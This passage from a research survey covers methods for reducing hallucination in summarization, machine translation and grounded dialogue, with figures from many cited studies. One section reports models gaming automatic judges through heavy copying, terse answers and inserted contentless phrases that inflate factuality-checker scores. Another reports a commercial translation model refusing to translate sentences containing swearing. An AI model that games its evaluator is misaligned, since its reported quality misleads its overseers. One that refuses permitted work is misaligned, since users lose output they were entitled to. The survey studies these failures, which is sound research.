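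As described earlier, annotators saw no loss of readability and a gain in faithfulness that could be due to chance, while the model's recall of the references' new words halved. Iyer and Caragea accept this loss and argue that BLooP reuses key content selectively instead of copying indiscriminately. They cite, among other evidence, the slightly higher precision of the remaining new words. But since the number of matching new words halved and precision barely changed, the total number of new words must also have roughly halved. BLooP therefore seems to have removed matching and non-matching new words in nearly equal proportion, as indiscriminate copying would. It was slightly more selective with new two-word sequences, keeping about 43 percent of the matching ones and 38 percent of the total by the same calculation.

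They also argue that BARTScore, an automatic measure of summary quality, improved more than ROUGE. However, they chose α to maximize BARTScore on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the version they used relies on a model trained on that collection's summaries, which copy heavily from the articles. A higher BARTScore is therefore weak evidence against copying. Copying could also leave readability unchanged, since sentences from a news article read well.

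A better argument that BLooP is selective is that it changed Llama's first choice at only about 10 percent of steps on CNN and Daily Mail articles and 7 percent on another news collection. When the model strongly prefers a new word, BLooP's bonus is too small to change the choice. But BLooP decides which word pairs to favor only by whether the words are adjacent in the article, and this affects even the summaries that Iyer and Caragea present as improvements. When summarizing an article about the football club Sheffield Wednesday, Llama with BLooP copied a whole sentence that lists the chief executive Paul Aldridge's former clubs and says when he joined.

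Word pairs from the article can also combine into an error, as in Gemma's summary of the same article. The club's chairman said that "the trio would form" a committee, but with BLooP, Gemma attributed the statement to Aldridge. "Aldridge said" and "said the" both occur in the article, so the false attribution received the bonus at every step. Gemma's summary without BLooP was also inaccurate, because it said Aldridge was a member of the committee.

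The evidence so far fits ordinary copying at least as well as selective reuse. Long and colleagues, who favor direct quotation, studied RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with their hallucinations marked, and found that answers that copied more from their sources had fewer unsupported statements. They also wrote prompts that make a model copy heavily without changing decoding. Running Llama with such a prompt, adjusted until the model copies as much as it does with BLooP, would show whether the two-word bonus helps beyond increasing copying.

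## Training summarizers with an entailment reward

Training can teach a model once to prefer supported text, avoiding the extra computation that lookahead needs for every summary. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs (rewards) instead of from reference texts.

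### The reward and the penalty

They started with T5, a Google language model, after ordinary training on XSum. Training then repeated three steps:

1. The model writes summaries for a batch of articles.
2. An entailment model estimates the probability that each article supports its summary. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.
3. Training makes a summary's words more likely if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. A second network, trained alongside the first, predicts what to expect.

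A model could earn this reward by copying a sentence or saying almost nothing. Roit and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

score = (1 − α) × log P(supported) − α × log(P_new / P_start)

P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the new and starting models assign to the summary. The second logarithm, averaged over summaries that the new model writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model assigns more probability to summaries that the starting model would rarely write. A larger α keeps the new model closer to the starting one.

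The ideal solution to this trade-off multiplies each summary's starting probability by P(supported)^((1−α)/α), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The exponent is 4 when α is 0.2 and 9 when α is 0.1. Suppose a model would write one of three summaries of our ferry story, with these invented probabilities:

| Summary | P(supported) | Starting model | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
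| Correctly reworded (lifeboats) | 0.80 | 65% | 81% | 73% | 49% | 10% |
| Copied (ran aground) | 0.99 | 10% | 15% | 27% | 51% | 90% |
| False (200 in hospital) | 0.10 | 25% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At α = 0.2 the false summary has almost disappeared. Weakening the penalty further only replaces a good paraphrase with a copy, because the entailment model scores copied text slightly higher.

### What the trained model wrote

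Roit and colleagues focused on two settings, α = 0.2 and α = 0.1. The summaries at α = 0.1 were also sampled more randomly, so the penalty doesn't explain the whole difference between the two settings. Three raters judged each system's summaries of 100 XSum articles, and the table gives the share of "yes" votes. The other figures cover the full test set.

| Measure | Ordinary training | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
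| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported, entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea, raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Understandable, raters | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Word coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Fragment density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
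| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |

They call the model with the weaker penalty their best because raters preferred it on support, main idea and conciseness. Its ROUGE score is lower, but ROUGE measures overlap with the reference summaries, which raters judged to be supported in only 23.6 percent of votes.

Copying can explain only a small part of the gain. Coverage rose by six points, which would correspond to about three points of faithfulness on Ladhak and colleagues' headline curve, but support as judged by raters rose by 29 points. The model also copied fewer words in total. Its average summary went from about 15 words found in the article and 7 new ones to about 13 and 4, so it mainly wrote less, cutting more new words than copied ones.

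Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training at α = 0.2. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime behind two arrests. In 13, it had switched to a broader description, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Dropping details is often right on XSum, where so many are invented. But the raters' question about conciseness favored leaving out minor details, and raters weren't asked whether useful ones were missing. The ratings therefore show that the summaries kept the main idea, but not whether they kept useful details.

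Model size also affected summary length. With the same settings, a T5 model with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while summaries from the versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed only slightly in length.

The same entailment model was much less useful as a filter. When Roit and colleagues removed the training pairs it rejected and trained in the ordinary way, raters judged only 31.3 percent of the summaries to be supported, and any improvement was within the margin of error. The filter kept 60 percent of the reference summaries, far more than raters would have accepted.

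### Learning from pairs of summaries

Reinforcement learning is expensive (each of the largest runs took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips). Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids generating new summaries during training. It uses pairs of existing summaries, one better than the other, and minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new / P_start) for the better − log(P_new / P_start) for the worse])

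where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new model raises the better summary's probability, relative to the starting model, by more than the worse one's. The setting β controls how far the model moves.

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, made such pairs from 14,000 documents in seven collections, each summarized by 13 models. Llama 3 70B scored every summary on the share of its sentences that were faithful, the share of key facts it covered, and the share of its sentences that conveyed a key fact (conciseness). The better summary in a pair had to average at least 80 percent, and the worse one had to average at least 20 points lower. They trained Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs, and also tried ordinary training on only the best-scoring summaries.

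| Training | Faithful | Key facts covered | Concise | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 69.6 |
| Pairs, all three qualities | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 69.1 |
| Pairs, faithfulness only | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 | not reported |
| Imitating the best summary | 89.4 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Imitating the most faithful summary | 90.3 | 54.5 | 53.6 | 55.9 |

Training on all three qualities raised faithfulness without reducing content or rewording. Imitation raised faithfulness less and reduced both. Llama 3 70B produced both the training scores and the scores in this table, so the human evaluation matters more than the table. When people judged 70 summaries per system, faithfulness rose from 90.2 to 98.0 percent and coverage of key facts from 63.6 to 69.7.

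### Learning from marked passages

A summary with one wrong phrase may be otherwise good, but DPO lowers or raises the probability of the whole text. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, penalize only the wrong phrase. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every span of text that the source didn't support. This gave 64,219 clean summaries and 47,678 with marked spans. Huang and colleagues compared three ways to use the marks, all of which also train on the clean summaries:

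- Gradient ascent reverses the usual loss on marked words, adding ε × log P(word), so that training pushes their probability down.
- Unlikelihood training adds −ε × log(1 − P(word)), which also falls as the word becomes less likely.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on faulty ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

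The first two look similar but behave very differently once a word is already unlikely. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient lowering the word's raw score has a magnitude of 0.99ε under gradient ascent but only 0.01ε under unlikelihood training. This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only at ε = 0.01 and could leave the model unable to write coherent text at higher values. Unlikelihood training still worked at ε = 0.7.

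With the baseline, ordinary training on the clean summaries, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.58 for consistency on conversations, as rated by GPT-4o. Gradient ascent raised the score to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and task vector negation to 4.76. Unlikelihood training improved the score for all four models on all three collections, but task vector negation lowered it for the smallest model on all three.

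These results provide little evidence about what readers lose. Huang and colleagues didn't measure length, content or copying, and didn't compare their methods with DPO. In their example conversation, Pam has to shop, cook and clean, so she asks Robert to pick up balloons for a birthday. The baseline summary includes her reasons but wrongly has Robert providing the shop's address. The summary after unlikelihood training correctly has him asking for the address but omits Pam's reasons.

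### Replacing the wrong name

A marked span shows a model what to avoid but not what to write instead. The entity replacement method by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, supplies a substitute after the summary is finished. They trained the model that chooses the substitute on XSum reference summaries whose names and numbers all appear in the article, paired with false versions made by swapping in other names or numbers of the same type. In one good repair, the method changed a footballer's name from "Alfreton" to "Mooney".

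Among the 95 changed summaries they checked, the share that was faithful rose from 23.8 to 59.5 percent, even though intrinsic errors increased. But the program changed only 13.3 percent of all summaries, so the gain over the whole test set would be about five percentage points. Some of the new errors replaced correct statements. For example, one summary said that three fugitives had been arrested, which a reader could infer from the article, but the program changed "three" to "two" because the article never used the word "three."

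Replacing a hallucinated detail with a correct one keeps the amount of detail constant, but it works only when the article contains a correct substitute. When the article has none, as with Helmut Kohl's age, the summarizer should remove the detail, which Roit and colleagues' model often learned to do.

### Learning the judge's mistakes

A model trained against an automatic judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the judge's own scores can't show whether this has happened. Roit and colleagues' human ratings offer some reassurance. With the weaker penalty, the entailment score rose by 31 points and human ratings of support rose by 29, so the raters saw nearly all of the improvement. With the stronger penalty, the entailment score rose by 19 points and the human ratings by 12.

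However, the reward can't remove errors that the entailment model doesn't detect. With the weaker penalty, most raters still found 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of these, the error was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title, and the entailment model had accepted most of those. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a title the article never mentioned. Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model relied on facts it had learned in training.

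Some judges give a summary a higher score when phrases with no factual content are added to it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested this in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* One summary, which gave a release date for the PlayStation 4, scored 0.33 out of 1 on AlignScore, a specialized faithfulness checker. Adding "The summary entails the information the document discusses" raised the score to 0.76. On average, such additions raised the scores of several checkers by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors. They affected GPT-4o mini much less, but it too relied on its own knowledge. When a document had been altered to contradict well-known facts, GPT-4o mini scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for unaltered documents.

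The KL penalty gives some protection against meaningless phrases. Suppose the starting model appends that sentence to one summary in a million, and that adding it raises the reward from log 0.33 to log 0.76. By the formula above, a summary with the sentence would be about 0.2 percent as likely as the same summary without it at α = 0.1, but nearly eight times as likely at α = 0.05. The penalty helps much less against copying and brevity, since the starting model already copies and writes short summaries fairly often.

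A second judge that played no part in training provides a more direct check. Roit and colleagues used a question-answering measure, which rose from 41.1 to 54.8 with the weaker penalty. Huang and colleagues' evidence is weaker here because GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave the main scores. Their summaries also improved on AlignScore, but nobody rated them by hand.

### Rewarding content as well as support

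A different judge can confirm that text is supported without showing that it is useful. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Copying Is Not Grounding* with models that write long answers from retrieved passages. They rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of supported sentences and tried several defenses. A "vacuous" sentence here is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

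| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied | Length in words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by support | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% |

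Every version improved the support score, but each also copied more from the source, produced shorter answers or answered less often. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but the answers became shorter and less informative.

Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence gets credit only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and less than half of its words are in copied runs of five words or more. Training compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. They tested four models on five collections. According to judges not used in training, the median error rate among sentences the models had worded themselves fell by 38 percent, and the median number of supported sentences of this kind rose by 46 percent. In every setting, the models copied less and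 refused less often than before.

Human annotators confirmed the main result for Llama 3.1 8B, finding that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 percent before training to 24.8 percent after. They also preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, with the rest tied, but this difference could be due to chance. The method does not reward refusals, so the trained models refused less often when the passages held no answer. In those cases, the automatic judge preferred the original model's refusal.

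Training can also reward information directly. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep a running summary while reading a long text in pieces. One reward measures how much the summary raises the probability of the correct answers to later questions. Another measures how much more likely the summary's words become given the previous summary and the newest piece of text, much like the comparison in context-aware decoding. A third reward depends on success at the final task.

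GPT-4.1, from a different model family, checked the results claim by claim. For scientific papers, the trained model's summaries contained 54.0 supported claims on average, versus 33.0 for the untrained model under the same length limit. The supported share fell from 98.0 to 97.5 percent, and unsupported claims rose from about 0.7 to 1.4 per summary. For notes on a user's goals and preferences in conversation, supported claims rose from 18.7 to 40.3 and the supported share from 84.4 to 91.8 percent.

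Jeong and colleagues argue that rewarding only information encourages a model to fabricate, because it can guess what later questions will be about. Their results for conversations are consistent with this. Without the second reward, 6.5 percent of claims contradicted the source or were made up, compared with 4.3 percent with it. For scientific papers, the rate was lower without the second reward (0.6 percent, compared with 1.1 percent with it), but those summaries contained fewer supported claims and led to fewer correct answers. The researchers didn't report how much of the added content was copied.

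## Translations that leave their source

A summarizer can lower its error rate by copying more or saying less, and many of the methods described so far did one or both. A translator can't do either. A German version of our ferry story can't reuse "ran aground off Oban", because nearly every word except the names and numbers has to be new. It would also be wrong if it left out the engineers who inspect the hull, though a summary could omit them.

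A summary is faithful if it follows from the article, but a faithful translation must also imply everything in the source. Word-for-word translation, the closest equivalent to copying, keeps the content but can sound foreign. If reducing invented content makes translations worse, it will most likely do so by making them sound less natural.

### Repetition, detached text and mistranslation

Most early studies of hallucination in translation provoked it, for instance by corrupting the training data or the input. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, looked for it under normal conditions. They trained a small German-to-English model and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences held out of the training data. There were too many translations to read, so the researchers used ten automatic methods to pick out suspicious ones, and professional translators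 labelled 3,415 of these. The translators judged 2,048 correct, found lesser errors in 1,073, and called 294 hallucinations.

| Kind | Number | Meaning of the German sentence | Model's translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetitive | 86 | When the rules make a compromise impossible, we speak of an aporia. | Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia. |
| Strongly detached | 90 | Bus and subway tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm. | The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm … |
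| Fully detached | 118 | Move into your room, open the window on the view, breathe deeply and marvel. | The staff were very friendly and helpful. |

The sentence about the hotel still mentions Stockholm, as its source does, but the one about the staff has nothing in common with its source. Both are fluent, so a reader who doesn't know German can't tell that anything is wrong.

Guerreiro and colleagues use the word "hallucination" only for translations that are detached from their source. If a translation of the ferry story said there were 221 passengers, or left out the injuries, they would call it an ordinary error. The wrong number would be an intrinsic hallucination under the definition used for summaries, so hallucination rates for translation and summarization aren't comparable. The 294 cases are about one in 4,400 of the held-out sentences, but the true rate must be higher because the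 translators read only a sample of the suspicious translations.

### The model's own confidence

The best detector that needed no human translation was also the simplest. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the L tokens it wrote:

confidence = (1/L) × Σ log P(wₖ | source, earlier tokens)

Dividing by L keeps a sentence from scoring badly just because it is long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives every word of a good translation a probability of 0.7. The model's confidence is then log 0.7, or −0.36. If it instead writes "The staff were very friendly and helpful", the word probabilities might be 0.1, 0.05, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones, but nothing in the source suggests "The staff", and those two words pull the average down to −1.03. The decoder can still choose this sentence if the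 alternatives it scores are even less probable.

The purpose-built detectors each looked for one symptom, and the symptoms were poor indicators of hallucination. One flagged a translation if its most repeated four-word phrase occurred at least two more times than any such phrase in the source. It raised no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 repetitive translations. It would miss even the aporia sentence, where "is the name of" occurs only twice. Another detector flagged identical translations of different sentences, and found 10 hallucinations along with 37 translations that were correct or had lesser errors. A third flagged translations for which the model's attention (the weight it gives to each source token) fell mostly on the marker that ends the sentence, which was believed to show that the model was ignoring the source. Nearly all the translations it flagged were correct.

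COMET-QE, a general model for estimating translation quality, missed almost all the fully detached translations. It recognized bad translations but didn't rank hallucinations below lesser errors. The confidence score did about as well as COMET, a related model that compares the output with a human translation. However, the labelled data included only translations that these detectors had flagged, so it would omit any hallucination that the translation model produced with high confidence and that no other method caught.

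Later detectors did better on the same translations. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) counts 323 hallucinations in the data and reports how many of each detector's alarms were correct when it was set to catch 90 percent of these hallucinations.

| Detector | Alarms that were right, all hallucinations | Alarms that were right, fully detached only |
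| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's confidence | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| How much the output depends on the source | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Similarity of meaning between the two sentences | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| Entailment in both directions | 24.1% | 60.4% |

The entailment method also flagged many incomplete translations, as we would expect, because it checks entailment in both directions. When even the best detector had to catch all kinds of hallucination, about three in four of its alarms were false, even though almost one in ten of the translations tested was a hallucination. In ordinary text, where hallucinations are much rarer, an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

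### Trying again after an alarm

False alarms do little harm if flagged sentences are only translated again. Guerreiro and colleagues' repair method flags a translation when the model's confidence is low, then has the model translate the sentence ten more times with random parts of the network switched off. COMET-QE picks the best of the ten.

They tried this on 200 flagged translations. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 percent, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two-thirds. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. Because the translators counted missing content as an error, the method can't have improved its results by leaving content out. COMET-QE is poor at detecting hallucinations but worked well here because it only had to tell a better translation from a worse one.

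A slightly altered copy of the same network could usually translate the sentence, so most of these hallucinations were due more to chance than to a lack of ability. Fully detached translations were the hardest to repair. They included only 44 different sentences, four of which were exact copies of sentences in the training data. Others contained long passages that appeared often in that data.

### Mismatched training pairs

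In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) had already produced both repetitive and detached translations by adding bad examples to the training data. They started with 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences and added 21,000 pairs in which the two sentences were unrelated. Each model then translated 21 test sentences.

| Added pairs | Hallucinations, German to English | Hallucinations, English to German |
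| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Each source sentence with its own unrelated translation | 7 | 3 |
| Many source sentences with the same unrelated translation | 9 (8 copied from training data) | 2 (both copied) |
| The same source sentence with many unrelated translations | 16 repetitive | 10 repetitive |

When many sources shared one translation, the model learned to produce that translation for sources outside its training data. A German sentence about an unpleasant situation became a footballer's comment on a victory. When one source had a thousand unrelated translations, the model had no consistent translation to learn and produced common phrases instead. For the same German sentence, it wrote "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and continued in that style. The training data for the models in the last row included the 21 test sentences, always with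 wrong translations, so the high counts there don't predict results on new text.

The usual evaluation would not have shown any of this. On an ordinary test set, the German-to-English models scored between 33.3 and 34.0 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, and the model trained without bad pairs scored 33.7.

Such errors can also multiply when one model is trained on another's output. Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the clean training data and used an automatic detector to estimate the number of hallucinations. It flagged 41 of the original human translations, 120 from the model trained without bad pairs, and 688 from the model trained on many sources paired with the same translation. The researchers suggest filtering out mismatched pairs or using loss truncation, the method tested earlier on headlines, but they didn't try either.

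### Helpful and harmful additions

Large language models can add to a translation in subtler ways. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) reports examples from Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. Some output began with "Certainly!" and an introduction to the translation. In other cases, the model declined to translate a sentence because it contained swearing. The hardest errors to catch were one or two extra words in a fluent, mostly correct translation.

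One English sentence described the acceleration of "its" nuclear and missile program as a threat to world peace, without naming the country. The Dutch translation inserted "van Noord-Korea" (North Korea's). The rest of the document may well have been about North Korea, but if that guess were wrong, the translation would blame the wrong country.

Other additions help. A newer model wrote out "New South Wales" when translating "NSW government architect" into Italian, and turned "Biden's DOJ" into the Italian for "Department of Justice". Human translators do this too, and call it explicitation. Unlike most true additions in news summaries, these expansions make no new claim, because the letters stand for the full name. Vasileva and Sim also approve of a translation in which "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop". That seems riskier to me, because Al's could be a bar.

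To find small additions in translations, researchers used a program that links each translated word to the source words it renders. They planned to flag any run of at least two or three unlinked words, and reported results for a minimum of two. Their test set had 197 English-to-Italian translations, 22 of them with additions. The method caught 17 of the 22 (77 percent), but also flagged 59 of the 175 translations without additions, so only 22 percent of the flagged translations had additions. The five additions it missed were single words, as when a view of the sea became a "breathtaking" view. Flagging single words would have caught these but raised too many false alarms.

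Only three of the 59 false alarms were helpful expansions. Most of the rest came from linking errors or from idiomatic translation, such as the three Italian words needed for "get" in a sentence about a toy train set. The program can't reliably find additions, which is a more immediate problem than deciding which ones to keep. Vasileva and Sim's other detector, a quality model trained on artificial additions, raised no false alarms on this set but caught only four of the 22 additions. The linking method did much better on a set with 54 larger additions, mostly refusals and explanations. It caught all of them, and 89 percent of its alarms were correct.

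### Languages with little training data

Results for Italian or German are weak evidence for how models handle languages with few training examples. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on 2,100 sentences, mostly about health, in 36 languages. They called a system usable for a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, which also counts matching sequences of letters. For major languages such as Spanish and Swahili, at least one system was usable in each direction. Of the 19 languages that aid organizations had prioritized, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translating from English.

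Some systems scored below 5 on BLEU when translating into languages such as Dinka, which Bansal and colleagues take as a sign that the language models hallucinated. That is plausible, but a clumsy translation or text in the wrong language could score just as low. GPT-5.4, for example, wrote Sorani Kurdish when asked for Kurmanji Kurdish. The Gemini and Claude models tested were also small, inexpensive versions, so stronger ones may do better.

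For such languages, developers often train a small model on a larger model's translations, which risks passing on hallucinations, as in Raunak and colleagues' experiment. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave the small model up to ten translations of each sentence instead of one. This seemed to reduce hallucination in most of their seven language pairs, so training on several targets for one source isn't harmful if the targets are reasonable translations.

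The exception was English to Bambara, which the larger model translates poorly. For that pair, using ten translations from beam search led to more hallucination than using one. To find ten different translations, beam search has to include improbable ones, and for Bambara those were often bad. Random sampling seemed to work better when the output was in a low-resource language, even though each sampled translation was worse on average. The evidence is indirect because Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues compared the meanings of outputs and references automatically instead of having people read the translations.

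### Accuracy and fluency within one sentence

None of these studies measured whether reducing hallucinations made translations sound less natural. Other researchers have studied whether accuracy and naturalness conflict in general. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) compares three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book". Professional annotators had marked the translations for errors, and the scores are out of 25.

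| German version | Wording | Accuracy | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | "gave" instead of "issued" | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | "issued", in the everyday past tense | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | "issued", in a tense typical of formal writing | 25.0 | 23.0 |

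Lim and colleagues found that, for most sentences in two collections with human ratings, the more accurate translations of a sentence tended to be less fluent. But when they pooled all the translations from the larger collection, which came from translation competitions, accuracy and fluency had a positive correlation of 0.39. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Easy sentences tend to get translations that are both more accurate and more fluent than those of hard sentences, which makes the two qualities positively correlated across a collection. The pooled correlation is therefore little help in choosing between translations of the same sentence.

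Lim and colleagues explain the conflict with Bayes' rule:

P(translation | source) ∝ P(source | translation) × P(translation)

The first factor on the right stands for accuracy and the second for fluency. If two good translations are about equally probable given the source, their products are about equal, so one with twice the accuracy factor must have about half the fluency factor. This trade-off arises from comparing only translations of similar overall quality, so a poor translation can still improve on both.

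The calculation may not explain the human ratings, either. Across sentences, the strength of the conflict measured by model probabilities had almost no correlation with its strength measured by human ratings. The rating method could also create a conflict by itself. Annotators file each error under accuracy or fluency, so among translations with the same total penalty, a better score on one means a worse score on the other.

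### A proof that the two conflict

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, make a stronger claim. They argue that in virtually every practical case, no system can be both as accurate as possible and perfectly natural, whichever accuracy measure we use. Their definitions are

accuracy = −(average of Δ)

naturalness = −D(Q, R)

where Δ measures how far a translation is from the meaning of the source or of a human translation. Q is the distribution of everything the system writes when it translates a large body of text, and R is the distribution of text originally written in the target language. D measures the distance between them and is zero only when they are identical. A perfectly natural system is one whose collected output nobody could tell from native text.

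The argument then has three steps:

1. Take a system with the best possible accuracy, and call the distribution of its output Q*. It is perfectly natural only if Q* equals R.
2. Q* depends on what the source texts say. R should not, because otherwise natural English would mean one thing when we translate from German and another when we translate from Japanese. An exact match would therefore be a coincidence.
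3. Let A(N) be the best accuracy of any system with naturalness of at least N. Demanding more naturalness rules out some systems and never adds any, so A(N) can only fall or stay level.

They also prove that A(N) is concave if mixing two systems never gives a distance greater than the average of their distances. Under that condition, tossing a coin to choose which of two systems translates each sentence gives at least their average naturalness at their average accuracy, much as it did with the headline controls. At the extremes, a small gain in one quality can therefore require a large loss in the other.

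Flamich and colleagues give the example "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", in which "Lehrerin" means a female teacher. "My teacher is nice" loses the gender, and "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd. Suppose half of our German sentences are about a female teacher and half about a male one. Suppose also that 98 percent of comparable native English sentences say only "my teacher", and the rest are split equally between "my female teacher" and "my male teacher". If D is total variation distance, a system that always states the gender is 0.98 away from native English, while one that matches native English exactly can state it in only 2 percent of sentences. Between these extremes, each additional percentage point of sentences that state the gender adds 0.01 to the distance.

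The argument depends mostly on the second step, which has a gap. If the accuracy measure accepts several translations as equally good, many systems tie for the best accuracy, and one of them might match R. The definition of naturalness is also unusual because it applies only to a system's whole output. Flamich and colleagues accept that a single translation can be both perfectly accurate and fluent, but a collection of flawless translations from German could still count as unnatural because it mentions Bavaria more often than English newspapers do.

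The experiments by Flamich and colleagues are better evidence of the size of the conflict between accuracy and naturalness than of its existence. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence, then chose the one with the best weighted sum of accuracy and naturalness, with naturalness measured by a language model's probabilities. As they changed the weight, one score fell as the other rose, along a concave curve, as predicted. But choosing by a weighted sum always gives such a curve, unless the same candidates win at every weight. Human ratings of systems from a 2024 competition are more informative. Among weaker systems, accuracy and fluency rose together, but among the best English-to-German and Japanese-to-Chinese systems, higher accuracy went with lower fluency. Unbabel's system, which Flamich and colleagues say was clearly optimized for COMET,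 led on automatic scores and had strong accuracy, but human judges preferred others.

### Invented content and literal style

The proof applies to systems that are already as accurate as possible for their level of fluency. A system that translates a sentence about subway tickets into one about a hotel is far from that limit. Replacing the hotel sentence with "Tickets for buses and the subway are too expensive" improves accuracy without reducing fluency.

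In the teacher example, none of the translations contains anything false. The system chooses between leaving out a detail and stating it awkwardly, as it does with Japanese honorifics. This conflict between completeness and style should be milder for closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan.

Perfect naturalness could require a system to invent content if R, the native English collection, covered different subjects from the source texts. For example, if R contained more football than the German texts did, a system could match it exactly only by writing about football where the source didn't. Flamich and colleagues mention the extreme case of a system that ignores its input and prints random native text, which is perfectly natural but useless. This problem comes from requiring translations to match the whole collection, whereas readers who want a translation to sound natural don't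 want its subject changed.

The accuracy score combines omissions, awkward choices and inventions, so it can't be used to measure how naturalness changes when only the inventions are removed. That would require a separate count of additions and ratings of how natural the same translations sound. In the Dutch example, at least, removing the addition should not make the translation less natural, since "its missile program" is as natural as "North Korea's missile program" in either language.

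## Conversation grounded in evidence

A good conversational reply usually contains things that no source could support. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they were on the ferry that ran aground off Oban, and asks whether anyone was hurt. The chatbot might sympathize, report from a news article that two people went to hospital with minor injuries, and ask how the person got home. The article supports only the statement about injuries, so an annotator who checks the whole reply against it will find most of the reply unsupported.

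A chatbot could avoid making things up by reciting the article and saying nothing else, but few people would want to keep talking to it. So a test of conversation has to measure whether replies are responsive and engaging, as well as how much they copy.

### Chatting from Wikipedia

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers on 1,365 topics, from Gouda cheese to Arnold Schwarzenegger. One person, the "apprentice", played a curious learner. The other, the "wizard", saw Wikipedia passages found by a search program and, before each reply, picked a sentence to use or chose to use none. The conversations were meant for training models to take the wizard's place.

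Dinan and colleagues told wizards to present their knowledge in a fun and engaging way rather than simply parrot it, and observed that both speakers mixed facts with personal feelings, as people do.

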